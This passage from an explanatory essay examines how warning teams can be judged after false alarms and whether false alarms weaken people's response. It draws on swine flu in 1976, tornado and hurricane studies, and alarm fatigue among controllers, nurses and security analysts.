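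Later reviewers mostly criticised how officials responded to the warning. In *Swine flu of 1976*, a 2009 interview in the Bulletin of the World Health Organization, Harvey Fineberg, who co-wrote the 1978 study, said the main flaw was treating making, testing and giving the vaccine as a single "go or no-go" decision. One adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would make officials stop and stockpile the vaccine instead, but got no answer. *Reflections*, a later chapter of the study, proposes that the injections should have waited for an agreed trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

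Sencer argued against waiting because a vaccine takes about two weeks to give immunity, and influenza can cross a city in that time. Leading sceptics in the states told the study's researchers that they could have planned and carried out vaccinations within two months of a new outbreak, which might have been too slow. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, accept that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate, but hold that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. The accusation of waste came up again after WHO's 2009 influenza declaration. According to Inside Story, a critic told a hearing that millions had been vaccinated "for no good reason".

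### Too few disasters to grade by

In the same 2009 interview, Fineberg compared dismissing a warning of a rare catastrophe to advising people not to insure their house this year because it won't burn down. That advice would save most people money, but it would still be foolish. An insurer can check its estimate of the risk against thousands of houses, but a team that watches for global catastrophes can't check its estimates this way because it has only one world to observe.

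The rule of three shows how little a quiet record can prove. If the weekly risk of disaster is p and the weeks are independent, the chance of n quiet weeks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%, and for small p that works out at about

p = 3/n

After 100 quiet weeks, the team can say with 95% confidence only that the weekly risk is below about 3%. A 3% weekly risk would mean a nearly 80% chance of a disaster within a year. To show that the weekly risk was below one in 1,000, the team would need 3,000 quiet weeks, or about 58 years, with the risk unchanged throughout.

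A critic who cites two quiet years as proof that a team exaggerates is reading too much into the record, and so is a team that cites them as proof that its low estimates were right.

### Other ways to grade a team

**Calibration on more common events.** A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A team that watches for pandemics can make hundreds of forecasts about smaller events, such as whether an outbreak will pass 100 cases by the end of the month. If it gives 400 events a 5% chance, about 20 should happen. If 60 happen, the team is underestimating the risk, and if two happen, it is overestimating it.

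Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who always gives the base rate is calibrated but doesn't show which events are more likely. The Brier score rewards forecasters both for calibration and for telling cases apart. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1.

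Suppose two of ten outbreaks spread abroad. One forecaster gives every outbreak a 20% chance of spreading, and so is off by 0.8 twice and by 0.2 eight times. Averaging the squares of these errors gives a score of 0.16. Another forecaster gives 60% to three outbreaks, including the two that spread, and 5% to the other seven. This forecaster gets a better score, about 0.07, even though one of the outbreaks given 60% did not spread. A forecasting group that watches for catastrophes, such as Sentinel, can score its forecasts on everyday questions this way.

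The Brier score works badly on the catastrophes themselves. In the earlier example, disasters strike one week in 1,000 and the team has a sign that raises the chance to about 8%. If the team always states the correct probability, it scores about 0.00093 over 100,000 weeks. Someone who always says the chance is zero scores 0.00100, which is only slightly worse, and collecting the data takes nearly 2,000 years. Good scores on common events are better evidence of skill, but that skill may not carry over to catastrophes. For example, a forecaster can know influenza seasons thoroughly and have little idea how likely a new pathogen is to cause a pandemic.

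A theory that predicts a disaster usually also predicts smaller events before it, and those can be checked sooner. The consultancy Gartner estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would happen during 1999, because many systems would already be handling dates in 2000. No critical failures were reported that year, and Quiggin concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was zero, even without further repairs. This goes a little too far. By the rule of three, zero failures in 1999 is compatible with an expected number of up to about three that year, and so with about six in 2000. Repairs also continued throughout 1999, so we can't tell from the quiet year what would have happened without them. Still, a handful of failures would be far less than the collapse that some people had predicted.

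In 1976 the obvious precursor to a pandemic was the spread of swine flu outside Fort Dix. *Swine Flu Chronology*, an appendix to the 1978 study, records a nationwide search in late February that found a few isolated cases in other states. All of them, except one doubtful case, were in people who had been in contact with pigs. Each further month without spread between people should have lowered the estimated chance of a pandemic, though not to zero, because in 1918 widespread outbreaks began months after the first one at an army camp in April.

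Drills can measure how often a team notices a planted sign and how long it takes to pass the case upward, without waiting for a disaster. Before the Y2K date change, officials rehearsed the system that would collect reports of failures, and the December exercise exposed problems while there was still time to deal with them. But organisers can only plant signs they have thought of. By the rule of three, a team that catches all of 20 planted signs could also still miss about one in seven such signs.

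### Excuses after the fact

A team could use these distinctions to explain away every false alarm. If nothing happens, it can say that it only meant a small chance, that the danger came close, or that its warning prevented the disaster. When Y2K brought no disaster, officials credited the repairs, and a few people who had predicted the end of civilisation suggested that the system really had collapsed and that someone was hiding the truth.

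The objection is strong against a team that gives vague warnings. Sencer and his superior refused to put a number on the chance of a pandemic, even when the health secretary asked, and were proud of it. They and other doctors thought numbers without laboratory evidence were unprofessional and would mislead the public. But no number of quiet months could disprove a "strong possibility" of unknown size, so the president had no grounds for changing course. Fineberg points out that an event is "possible" at one chance in ten and also at one in a million.

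A team should publish a probability, a deadline and resolution criteria before the outcome is known. Resolution criteria specify the exact observations that will settle whether the event happened and who will judge them. For example, "There is a 5% chance that by 30 June health ministries in three countries will confirm cases in people who had no contact with animals" can be scored, but "We are worried about this virus" cannot. *Reflections* similarly recommends publicly stating the assumptions behind a decision and the evidence that would change it.

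Each excuse then needs its own evidence. A team that wants credit for a near miss has to say in advance how close an event must come to count. A team that expects its warning to prevent harm should name the places where it expects little action and say what it expects to happen there. If those places come through equally well, as Italy did, the claim that the warning averted harm becomes much weaker. Even if the team publishes all this, a single 5% warning with no disaster after it doesn't show whether the estimate was right, and a team that deals only in the rarest events may never issue enough warnings for a fair test. Its published forecasts on more common questions are then the best evidence that its 5% estimates are well calibrated.

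## Whether the public stops listening after false alarms

The earlier comparison of a loose alert rule with a strict one assumed that extra false alarms would cut the share of alerts people heed from 90% to 60%. Researchers have tried to measure the actual drop in laboratories, in interviews after hurricanes and tornadoes, and in casualty records. Most of this work suggests that false alarms weaken the response to warnings less than in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, and one large set of surveys found no weakening.

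### Experiments with shocks and road salt

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz began this line of research with his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened participants with painful shocks that he then cancelled. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, he found that every false alarm made the warning system seem less trustworthy. Barnes (2006), in *Public Perceptions of Flash Flood False Alarms*, points out that Breznitz's experiments left out social context and the media. Someone who hears a flood siren can ring a neighbour or turn on the news, and most people do something like this before they act.

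In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) had 388 University of Washington students play the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights, with a little money at stake. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a night that froze cost $5,000. By the cost-loss rule, the manager should therefore salt whenever the chance of freezing is at least 20%. A computer program advised the students, and LeClerc varied the probability of freezing at which it recommended salting. He excluded 34 participants who salted every night or gave outlying temperature estimates, leaving 354.

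The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights, so the program's record differed a good deal between groups. The compliance score compares participants' choices with those of a control group that got no advice. A score of 1.00 means the advice had no influence.

| Program advised salting at | Nights with advice | False alarms | Freezes missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
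| 10% or more | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% or more | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% or more | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% or more | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Trust rose steadily as false alarms fell, but compliance did not. The students said they trusted the 40% program most, yet it had no influence on their choices, perhaps because it missed 11 of the 18 freezes. The 10% program recommended salting on nearly every night, so its advice carried little information. Some of it was also bad, because salting at a 10–20% chance of freezing costs more than it saves on average. Students were right to ignore some of this advice, but they often did so on the wrong nights, and the 10% group made the worst decisions of the four.

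*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), the published version of the experiment, concludes that very high and very low levels of false alarms both harm decisions, and that a slight reduction makes no significant difference. The researchers described the cry-wolf effect as moderate in size, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). But the experiment tested only false-alarm ratios from 53% to 68%, and a team that watches for rare disasters may have a ratio above 90%.

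A more recent online experiment by Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), described in Nautilus, compared the effects of false alarms and missed events. Participants spent points on protection against extreme seasons over ten rounds. Those who often received false alarms bought less protection than those with more accurate forecasts. Participants whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons bought more, whether or not there was a warning, because they had stopped believing forecasts of a safe season. A team that raises its threshold to protect its credibility can therefore lose credibility in another way, since people may stop assuming they are safe when there is no warning.

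### Tornado warnings

The false-alarm ratio for American tornado warnings varies from place to place, which lets researchers test whether it is linked to casualties. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed casualties from 1986 onwards and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher ratios, even after allowing for the tornadoes' intensity and frequency and for how much notice people had. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) puts the increase at 29–40% in regions with high ratios, but does not define a high ratio.

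Simmons and Sutter measured deaths and injuries, so the effect matters if it is real. However, they did not observe whether anyone took shelter, and they acknowledged that casualties are an indirect measure of sheltering. Something else about the areas with many false alarms could have contributed to the deaths.

In 2017 The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that American forecasters had since raised their threshold for issuing warnings, so they missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons saw merit in having fewer false alarms.

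Trainor and colleagues came closer to observing behaviour. Between 2008 and 2010 they telephoned households in 17 American counties within a month of a tornado or a tornado warning, and asked in 804 interviews whether people had taken any protective action. They compared the answers with each county's official false-alarm ratio over three years. The odds of acting were about 2% lower for each extra percentage point in the ratio. At that rate, if 70% of people would otherwise have acted, about 66% would act if the ratio were ten points higher. The odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing fell by nearly 5% per point.

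These estimates can replace the assumption in the earlier example. The strict rule had a false-alarm ratio of 62.5%, and the loose rule had a ratio of about 92%. If people heed 90% of the strict rule's alerts, the estimate for taking any protective action implies that they would heed about 83% of the loose rule's, which leaves the loose rule slightly ahead. The steeper estimate for sheltering implies about 68%, which makes the strict rule better. Applying tornado results to much rarer disasters is a stretch, but an effect this large would matter when a team sets its threshold.

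Trainor and colleagues urge caution about their result because only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part, and the sample had too many women, white people and people over 65. About 65% of respondents rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, where 1 meant "never", although most of the areas had official false alarm ratios above 50%. After the researchers allowed for other factors, the official ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, and people's impressions did not predict whether they acted.

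Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, linked both perceived false alarms and perceived missed tornadoes to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to a weaker intended response to a hypothetical warning. Their result supports a cry-wolf effect, but only on what people say they would do.

The main evidence against the effect comes from *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which reports four online surveys of 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states in the summer of 2016. On average, people thought 39% of tornado warnings in their area were false alarms. The actual rate was about 87%, and it was not correlated with people's estimates. It also did not predict whether they said they had acted on a past warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, with the odds rising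 by 0.8% for each percentage point in their estimate.

People who thought warnings were accurate were also more likely to have acted. People who follow the weather closely may notice more false alarms, think better of the forecasts and take more precautions, which could explain the apparent contradiction. If so, the surveys measured interest in tornadoes as well as the effect of false alarms.

Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement between the two studies. The Trainor estimate implies that the odds of acting on a warning are about seven times lower in a county where every warning is false than in one where none is. The Lim surveys found slightly higher odds in such a county, and their margins of error rule out a drop of much more than half. Memory may explain some of the gap, since Trainor's team asked about a warning from the past month and Lim's participants recalled an earlier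 one. The Southeast also had few counties with low false alarm ratios for comparison, and about 30% of the participants lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false.

Lim and colleagues advise forecasters who are "on the fence" about a tornado warning to issue it. This advice is reasonable for tornadoes in the Southeast, where false alarm ratios are already very high and the evidence suggests that one more false alarm does little harm.

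### Hurricanes, floods and bushfires

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for Hurricane Bertha and then Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. Less than two weeks after Fran, the geographers Dow and Susan Cutter had interviewers question 271 residents of two South Carolina towns at the entrances of large shops (Dow 1998, *Crying Wolf*). About three-quarters of the people approached agreed to take part.

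More people evacuated for Hurricane Fran (60%) than for Hurricane Bertha (42%), even though the earlier evacuation for Bertha had proved unnecessary. But Fran was the stronger storm, which could have hidden a modest cry-wolf effect. 76% of people made the same choice both times.

Dow and Cutter also asked whether people would leave if another hurricane approached. Most of the 21% who said no thought their homes were safe, and only a few mentioned earlier false alarms. Of this group, 81% had stayed home for both storms, so a wasted trip cannot explain their refusal. However, only 6–8% of respondents named the governor's office as the most reliable source of information, compared with 15–18% for the Weather Channel, a television station. Dow concluded that false alarms had not changed people's decisions but that officials had lost a good deal of credibility. Residents who could follow a storm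 on television may have needed the officials less.

Barnes asked residents of Denver's floodplains about false alarms in a postal survey in 2004 and 2005, and 419 people replied, a response rate of 16.5%. 78% said they would prefer more flash-flood warnings even if that meant more false alarms, and 77% disagreed that one or two false alarms would reduce their confidence in later warnings. A third of respondents aged 18 to 35 did not want more warnings if that meant more false alarms, compared with 7% of those over 75.

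These answers show that people accept false alarms in principle, but Barnes notes that people may not act as they say they will. The question also covered only one or two false alarms, and someone who readily forgives two may not forgive eight.

Barnes mentions earlier research, based on interviews with emergency managers, which found that false alarms did not reduce the managers' own confidence, though the managers expected the public to lose confidence. If officials generally think this way, they may set thresholds too high because they fear a public reaction that would not happen.

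Of these hazards, Australian bushfires are the most similar to a rare catastrophe, because agencies warn about them repeatedly but a major disaster comes only once every ten or twenty years. *Crying Wolf* (Mackie, 2011), an earlier literature review, noted that researchers who called the cry-wolf effect a myth often went on to describe it. One wrote in the same paper that there was little evidence for the effect and that repeated cyclone warnings could lead to complacency.

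Mackie's doctoral thesis, *Warning Fatigue* (2013), found that warning fatigue was probably real for hazards with a long lead time, even though studies of fast-moving disasters had found little sign of it. She developed a questionnaire and gave it to people in fire-prone communities during the 2011–12 fire season. Fatigue had five parts: low trust, a feeling of being over-warned, false alarms, scepticism and helplessness. *Warning fatigue is not a myth*, a summary from Bushfire CRC, the research centre that funded her, reports that fatigue reduced people's attention to warnings.

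Warning fatigue was highest at the start of the season and then fell. If official warnings that came to nothing had been the main cause, it should have risen over the summer. Mackie suggests that news stories over the winter had tired people of the subject before the first official warning. A warning agency cannot fix that by raising its own threshold. The questionnaire measured attitudes, so it does not show how many people would have stayed at home in a fire.

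### Why the findings differ

Researchers have used the same terms for different measurements, so the table sorts the main studies by how they measured false alarms and the public's response.

| Study | False alarms | Response | Cry-wolf effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeClerc and Joslyn | Set by the experimenters | Choices in a game | Yes, moderate |
| Simmons and Sutter | Official records | Deaths and injuries | Yes |
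| Trainor and colleagues | Official records | Actions in the past month | Yes |
| Trainor and colleagues | People's impressions | Actions in the past month | No |
| Lim and colleagues | Official records | Recalled actions | No |
| Lim and colleagues | People's impressions | Recalled actions | Slight reverse |
| Ripberger and colleagues | People's impressions | Intentions | Yes |
| Dow and Cutter | Two evacuations | Evacuation | Little or none |
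| Barnes | One or two, hypothetical | Stated attitudes | No, for most people |

In the table, Ripberger's team found that false alarms affected people's intentions, while Dow and Cutter found almost no effect on behaviour. We would expect the reverse if people claimed to be more patient with false alarms than they are, although that would explain Barnes's result.

Official false alarm ratios and people's impressions of them are nearly unrelated, so studying one reveals little about the other. Part of the reason is that people define "false alarm" differently. When Trainor's interviewers asked what it meant, about 41% described a reasonable forecast that didn't come true, and 35% described a warning with no good cause, in some cases a lie. Others had in mind a siren test or a malfunction, and a few said that there was no such thing with tornadoes. When these people rate how common false alarms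 are, they are rating different things. People may also learn from false alarms without counting them. Someone who has sheltered in a bathroom three times for nothing may be slower to go the fourth time, and still say that the warnings are usually right.

Explaining a false alarm may help keep people willing to respond to later warnings, but the evidence is thin. In 1996, people in South Carolina could see on television that Hurricane Fran had hit North Carolina, so they had good reason to consider the warning a near miss. Barnes cites a false alarm about a dam failure in California that frustrated residents but did not make them less willing to respond. Mackie's briefing note *False Alarms and Near Misses* sensibly advises agencies to explain what happened, because one false alarm that people understand usually does not reduce their later response. In the tornado interviews, however, people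 who thought false alarms were unjustified were no less likely to take protective action than people who thought they were honest mistakes.

**The burden of complying.** The cost-loss rule applies to recipients too. An American tornado warning comes true about one time in four, but going to an inside room for half an hour takes so little effort that it would still be worthwhile if the figure were one in twenty. Leaving home for several days is a much greater burden. About 7% of the residents in Dow and Cutter's study stayed because of work, and others worried about whether they could get back. False alarms should therefore matter most where the burden is greatest, and people who stop complying in such cases may be judging correctly. However, the studies do not fit this prediction well, since the evidence for an effect is stronger for sheltering from tornadoes than for evacuating from hurricanes.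 None of them tested it properly by varying the burden of complying while keeping the number of false alarms the same.

### Two mistaken alerts

At 8:08 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii received an alert that warned of an incoming ballistic missile and ended "THIS IS NOT A DRILL." The state's emergency agency had sent it by mistake and took 38 minutes to send a correction. Some people called their families to say goodbye. Many looked for confirmation first, asking neighbours or searching online, where a member of Congress had already posted that the alert was false. Others noticed that the air-raid sirens were silent.

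DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues surveyed residents after the false missile alert. At least one respondent said he could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be better prepared for the next missile alert. These are statements of intention, and there has been no real missile since to show whether people would respond. People did look for a second source on their own initiative. Those who did were right to doubt this alert, but checking would have delayed their response if the missile had been real.

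The siren below the Tolt Dam provides a better test because it kept giving false alarms. In July 2020, a loudspeaker told Carnation's 2,000 or so residents that the dam had failed and that they should leave immediately. A real failure would have left them an hour at most, and cars soon blocked the road out of town. According to Nautilus, seven more false alarms followed over four years. After the sixth, in August 2023, the city declared a state of emergency to press Seattle, which owns the dam, to repair the system. Seattle installed a new one that October. Residents complained that it was too quiet, and the following March it gave the eighth false alarm.

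Each time the alarm sounded, the mayor drove to the evacuation site in the hills and found that "nobody's coming up." The contrast with the traffic jam of July 2020 suggests a large change in behaviour. But this is one man's account, and some residents may have stayed put because they had already learned online that the alarm was false. The director of the town's centre for older people said the false alarms had also helped the centre understand the evacuation procedure better.

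Several conditions in Carnation could have weakened people's response. All the emergency soundings in those four years were false. Faulty equipment and a crew's mistake caused them, rather than reasonable judgements about an uncertain threat, and complying meant leaving town. By contrast, Denver residents in Barnes's survey were thinking of one or two warnings about a storm that people could see. Jungkyu Rhys Lim, who led the tornado surveys, told Nautilus that responses to a familiar hazard may not be a good guide to responses to an unprecedented dam breach. For a team that warns of unprecedented events, Carnation may be a closer parallel than the tornado studies.

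### Adding the probability

LeClerc gave half of his advised groups the probability of freezing as well as the advice, and this helped more than any change in the threshold. Among students whose program used the correct 20% threshold, those who saw the probability had a compliance score of 1.20, compared with 1.11 for those who saw only the advice. They also rated their trust higher, at 2.83 compared with 2.42, although this difference was only marginally significant.

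Their decisions improved too. The average expected cost per night was $1,084 for the control group, $1,050 for students given only the advice, and $991 for students given the advice and a probability. The lowest possible figure was $920, so advice alone closed about a fifth of the gap between the control group and that figure, while advice with a probability closed more than half. Salting every night would have cost $1,000 a night, so students with only the advice did slightly worse than if they had ignored the forecasts and always salted. Raising the program's threshold from 20% to 30% without adding probabilities had no significant effect on compliance, trust or decisions.

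One plausible reason is that a student who has read "30% chance of freezing" does not feel deceived when the roads stay dry. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate* reports a similar result from a game built on the same cost-loss problem. Probabilities were better than firm recommendations at getting people to take precautions, because firm recommendations conveyed false certainty and so were more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. A follow-up study found little evidence that explaining how the risk led to the recommendation could replace giving the probability.

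Tornado warnings normally outline an area on a map without showing how likely a tornado is. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports two experiments in which people understood the warnings better when they included probabilities.

Probabilities may help less with the rarest disasters. LeClerc, reviewing earlier research, notes that people sometimes treat a probability near zero as no risk, and that an unlikely event seems less likely to people who have repeatedly seen it not happen than to people who have only read its probability. A town that has received 20 accurate warnings of a 5% chance of disaster, with no disaster after any of them, may therefore act as though the next 5% chance were smaller. Telling people what to do at that probability should help, and in the cost-loss game a forecast that combined a recommendation with the probability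 had most of the advantages of both.

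## What repeated false alarms do to the people on watch

A household in tornado country may get a handful of warnings a year, while an intensive-care nurse hears hundreds of alarms in a shift and has to respond to each one. People who work with alarms all day get a good idea of how often the alarms are true and adjust how they respond.

Psychologists distinguish compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means relaxing when it is silent on the assumption that it would have sounded if something were wrong. A family whose smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast stops getting up for it, so compliance falls. If the detector stays silent through a kitchen fire, the family starts checking the stove, so reliance falls.

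Ignoring alarms has benefits too. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots do a task like flying while an alert system monitored for other aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied less with the alerts and did better at the flying task.

When disasters are rare, staff tend towards low compliance and high reliance. In the earlier worked example, only one alert in twelve was true, and only about one silent week in 10,000 was unsafe. People on that team would learn from experience to doubt alerts and trust silence. Both lessons are accurate, but someone who acts on both is no longer watching for disasters.

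### Alarms in a simulated chemical plant

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments in which 256 students played control-room operators. An alarm system checked about six containers of a chemical a minute and showed a green or red light for each. The student had five seconds to send the container back for rework or let it pass, while also doing mental arithmetic to order supplies. Students gained two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one.

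For every student, the alarm caught 80% of the bad containers and also went off for 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied only the share of containers that were bad, from 5% to 81%, which raised the share of alarms that were true from 10% to 90%. Students practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw the exact figures.

In the first experiment, students had no way to check an alarm. Both kinds of mistake were equally bad, so the cost-loss rule gives a threshold of 50%, which means answering every alarm if more than half are true and otherwise ignoring them all. Many people instead answer alarms about as often as they prove true, which is called probability matching. If 30% of alarms are true and there is no clue to which ones, someone who answers 30% of them will be right 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), while someone who ignores them all will be right 70% of the time.

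| Alarms that were true | Silences that were correct | Right about alarms with the best fixed rule | Right about alarms with probability matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 90% (ignore all) | 82% |
| 30% | 93% | 70% (ignore all) | 58% |
| 50% | 86% | 50% (either) | 50% |
| 70% | 72% | 70% (answer all) | 58% |
| 90% | 41% | 90% (answer all) | 82% |

When at least 70% of alarms were true, 16 of 21 students answered nearly all of them. When half or fewer were true, only three of 35 did. Another 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, and the remaining 16 answered some and ignored others. These last 16 answered more often than they would have if they had matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. When half the alarms were true, for example, they answered 66%. They seem to have been reluctant to ignore the alarms completely, even when that would have earned more points.

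The students who ignored nearly every alarm showed a strong cry-wolf effect, but this was a good strategy in the experiment, and it also left them more time for the arithmetic. If missing a bad container had cost twenty times as much as reworking a good one, they should have answered every alarm, even when only 10% were true. Manzey and colleagues therefore recommend binding orders to respond to alarms wherever a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Airline pilots already normally have to follow every instruction from their collision-avoidance system.

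In the second experiment, 80 students could check any alarm by opening an image of the container. The image always gave the right answer but took about eight seconds away from the arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, students checked most of them, and nobody ignored nearly all of them. Students in that group made the right decision on 98% of alarms, compared with 82% when 70% of alarms were true, because students who trusted the alarm were more likely to skip the check. But checking took time, and in the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, students completed about a fifth fewer supply orders than students who could not check.

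Making the check take about 14 seconds changed little. Only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. Adding a third task in the final experiment brought the cry-wolf effect back. Students ignored most alarms when 90% were false, but checking was still the most common response when 70% were false.

A heavier workload also made students more likely to accept a green light without checking it. When 93% of green lights were correct, students checked about 40% of them with two tasks but only about 9% with three. When 98% were correct, students with two tasks checked almost none.

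The participants were students who responded with a click, and their check was always right, whereas a real one can be wrong. Still, the results suggest that people with spare time will look into even unreliable alarms, so a team that loses staff may start missing true signals even though its alarms are as reliable as before.

### Why air traffic controllers may be different

Air traffic control software warns a controller when two aircraft are on course to come too close. Accident researchers have partly blamed the cry-wolf effect for some collisions. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for the effect in radar tracks and alert data from 495 real alerts. Of these alerts, 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% across control centres.

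Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that the unanswered alerts were true ones or that controllers responded more slowly. A conference version of the analysis, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, also found that aircraft came too close to each other no more often at these centres.

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a study for the US aviation regulator, used voice recordings from 607 conflict alerts and found that controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. Controllers at en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, did not respond to 62% of the alerts, and none of these cases led to an error. When controllers did act, they acted before the alert 67% of the time. The researchers estimated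 that 81–87% of conflict alerts were a nuisance, meaning that they were valid by the software's rules but gave controllers no useful information.

The most likely explanation is that controllers have their own view of the traffic. Students who couldn't check an alert had only the red light and their knowledge of how often it was right. Controllers follow the aircraft continuously, so they can check every alert without extra effort and dismiss one because the two aircraft are safe, rather than because most alerts are false. If this is right, controllers should do worse when their own view is poor. Wickens and colleagues found some evidence of this. When a conflict was harder to visualise, controllers relied more on the alerting system but complied with it less.

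In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from eleven months in West African airspace and found that 313 were false. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 said the false alerts increased their workload. Seven said they suppressed the alerts without analysing them, while the others analysed each one first. No accident or incident followed, perhaps because the controllers had other, more accurate tools that warned of conflicts earlier. But two true alerts are too few to show whether a controller who suppresses alerts would miss a real conflict. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of controllers' associations, notes that nuisance alerts have led some air traffic services to switch off their safety systems.

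Analysts who watch for a pandemic or a missile attack can seldom check an alarm the way a controller can by looking at the traffic. The students who could not check their alarms, or were too busy to, may therefore be a better guide than the controllers to how false alarms affect these analysts.

### Hospital alarms

Devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient per day (one every 105 seconds), and sometimes as many as 1,503, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026). More than 80% need no action. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (2024) cites a similar volume, 950–987 a day, but reports that only 15.3% were false.

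The figures are compatible because they count different things. The international standard for medical alarms calls an alarm actionable if staff are expected to intervene within a set time to keep the patient from getting worse. A monitor that correctly detects a brief dip in oxygen has given a true alarm that may need no action. Better sensors would not prevent such alarms, and nurses can tire of them as easily as of false ones.

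In interviews for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025), one nurse described silencing a repeated alarm without checking it if the patient had been in intensive care for several days. Another described a patient whose blood pressure suddenly dropped while a colleague had her back turned. Someone had silenced the alarm, so staff noticed late. They resuscitated the patient, whose recovery was "less than ideal".

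Doctors also override most alerts from prescribing software. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) gives a median override rate of 87% for drug-interaction warnings, with a range of 49% to 96%. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (2018) reports that the override rate for drug-allergy warnings at two large academic centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

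An override is weak evidence of fatigue, though. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out that a doctor may override an alert because it is a duplicate, the exception is already known, or the prescription is justified. Like the controllers' unanswered alerts, many overrides could be sound decisions. To learn whether they are, a hospital would have to measure how often staff override the alerts that matter.

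Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, separated two possible causes of fatigue: overload, from too much work and the effort of telling useful alerts from useless ones, and desensitisation, from seeing the same alert again and again. Extra staff would relieve overload but might do little about an alert that everyone has learned to click away. Most evidence does not separate the causes. For example, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who got fewer than ten, but the nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients and more to do.

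### Security centres and risk-based alerting

Network security centres get more alerts than their analysts can read. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, recorded 15,060 alerts in a week at one company, 1,866 of them from an attack the researchers staged. All came from one of the company's several tools, which monitored 44 servers. At ten minutes per alert, five full-time analysts could check about 1,200 alerts a week one by one, leaving 92% unexamined. In practice, analysts can dismiss many identical alerts at once, so the true share is probably lower.

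Ndichu and colleagues call the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision the uninvestigated rate. They treat it as a measure of alert fatigue, along with the false-positive rate and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Industry reports describe growing backlogs of alerts. Analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts or reading only those marked severe, and a skilled attacker can exploit both habits.

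Risk-based alerting gives each event a score, adds up the scores for each computer or user, and calls an analyst only when the total passes a threshold. Suppose a PDF reader crashes, a new user account appears and an unusual amount of data leaves the network. None of these alone would justify an investigation, but if all three happen on one computer within a day, someone may have broken in and be stealing files.

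The method is popular, and one centre reported that the share of its alerts that were true rose from 7% to 33%. Uetz and colleagues carried out the first systematic test. They ranked all the alerts by a score that combined five features: the alert's official severity, how many alerts the same computer produced at about the same time, how many different kinds there were, how rare the alert was and how irregular its timing was. They set the weights for each of eight data sets using only the other seven, so they always tested the method on new data.

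They measured quality by the area under the curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Random ordering scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Ranking method | Average score over eight data sets |
|---|---|
| Official severity | 0.72 |
| Variety of alerts within an hour | 0.87 |
| All five features combined | 0.92 |
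| All five, using only earlier alerts | 0.75 |

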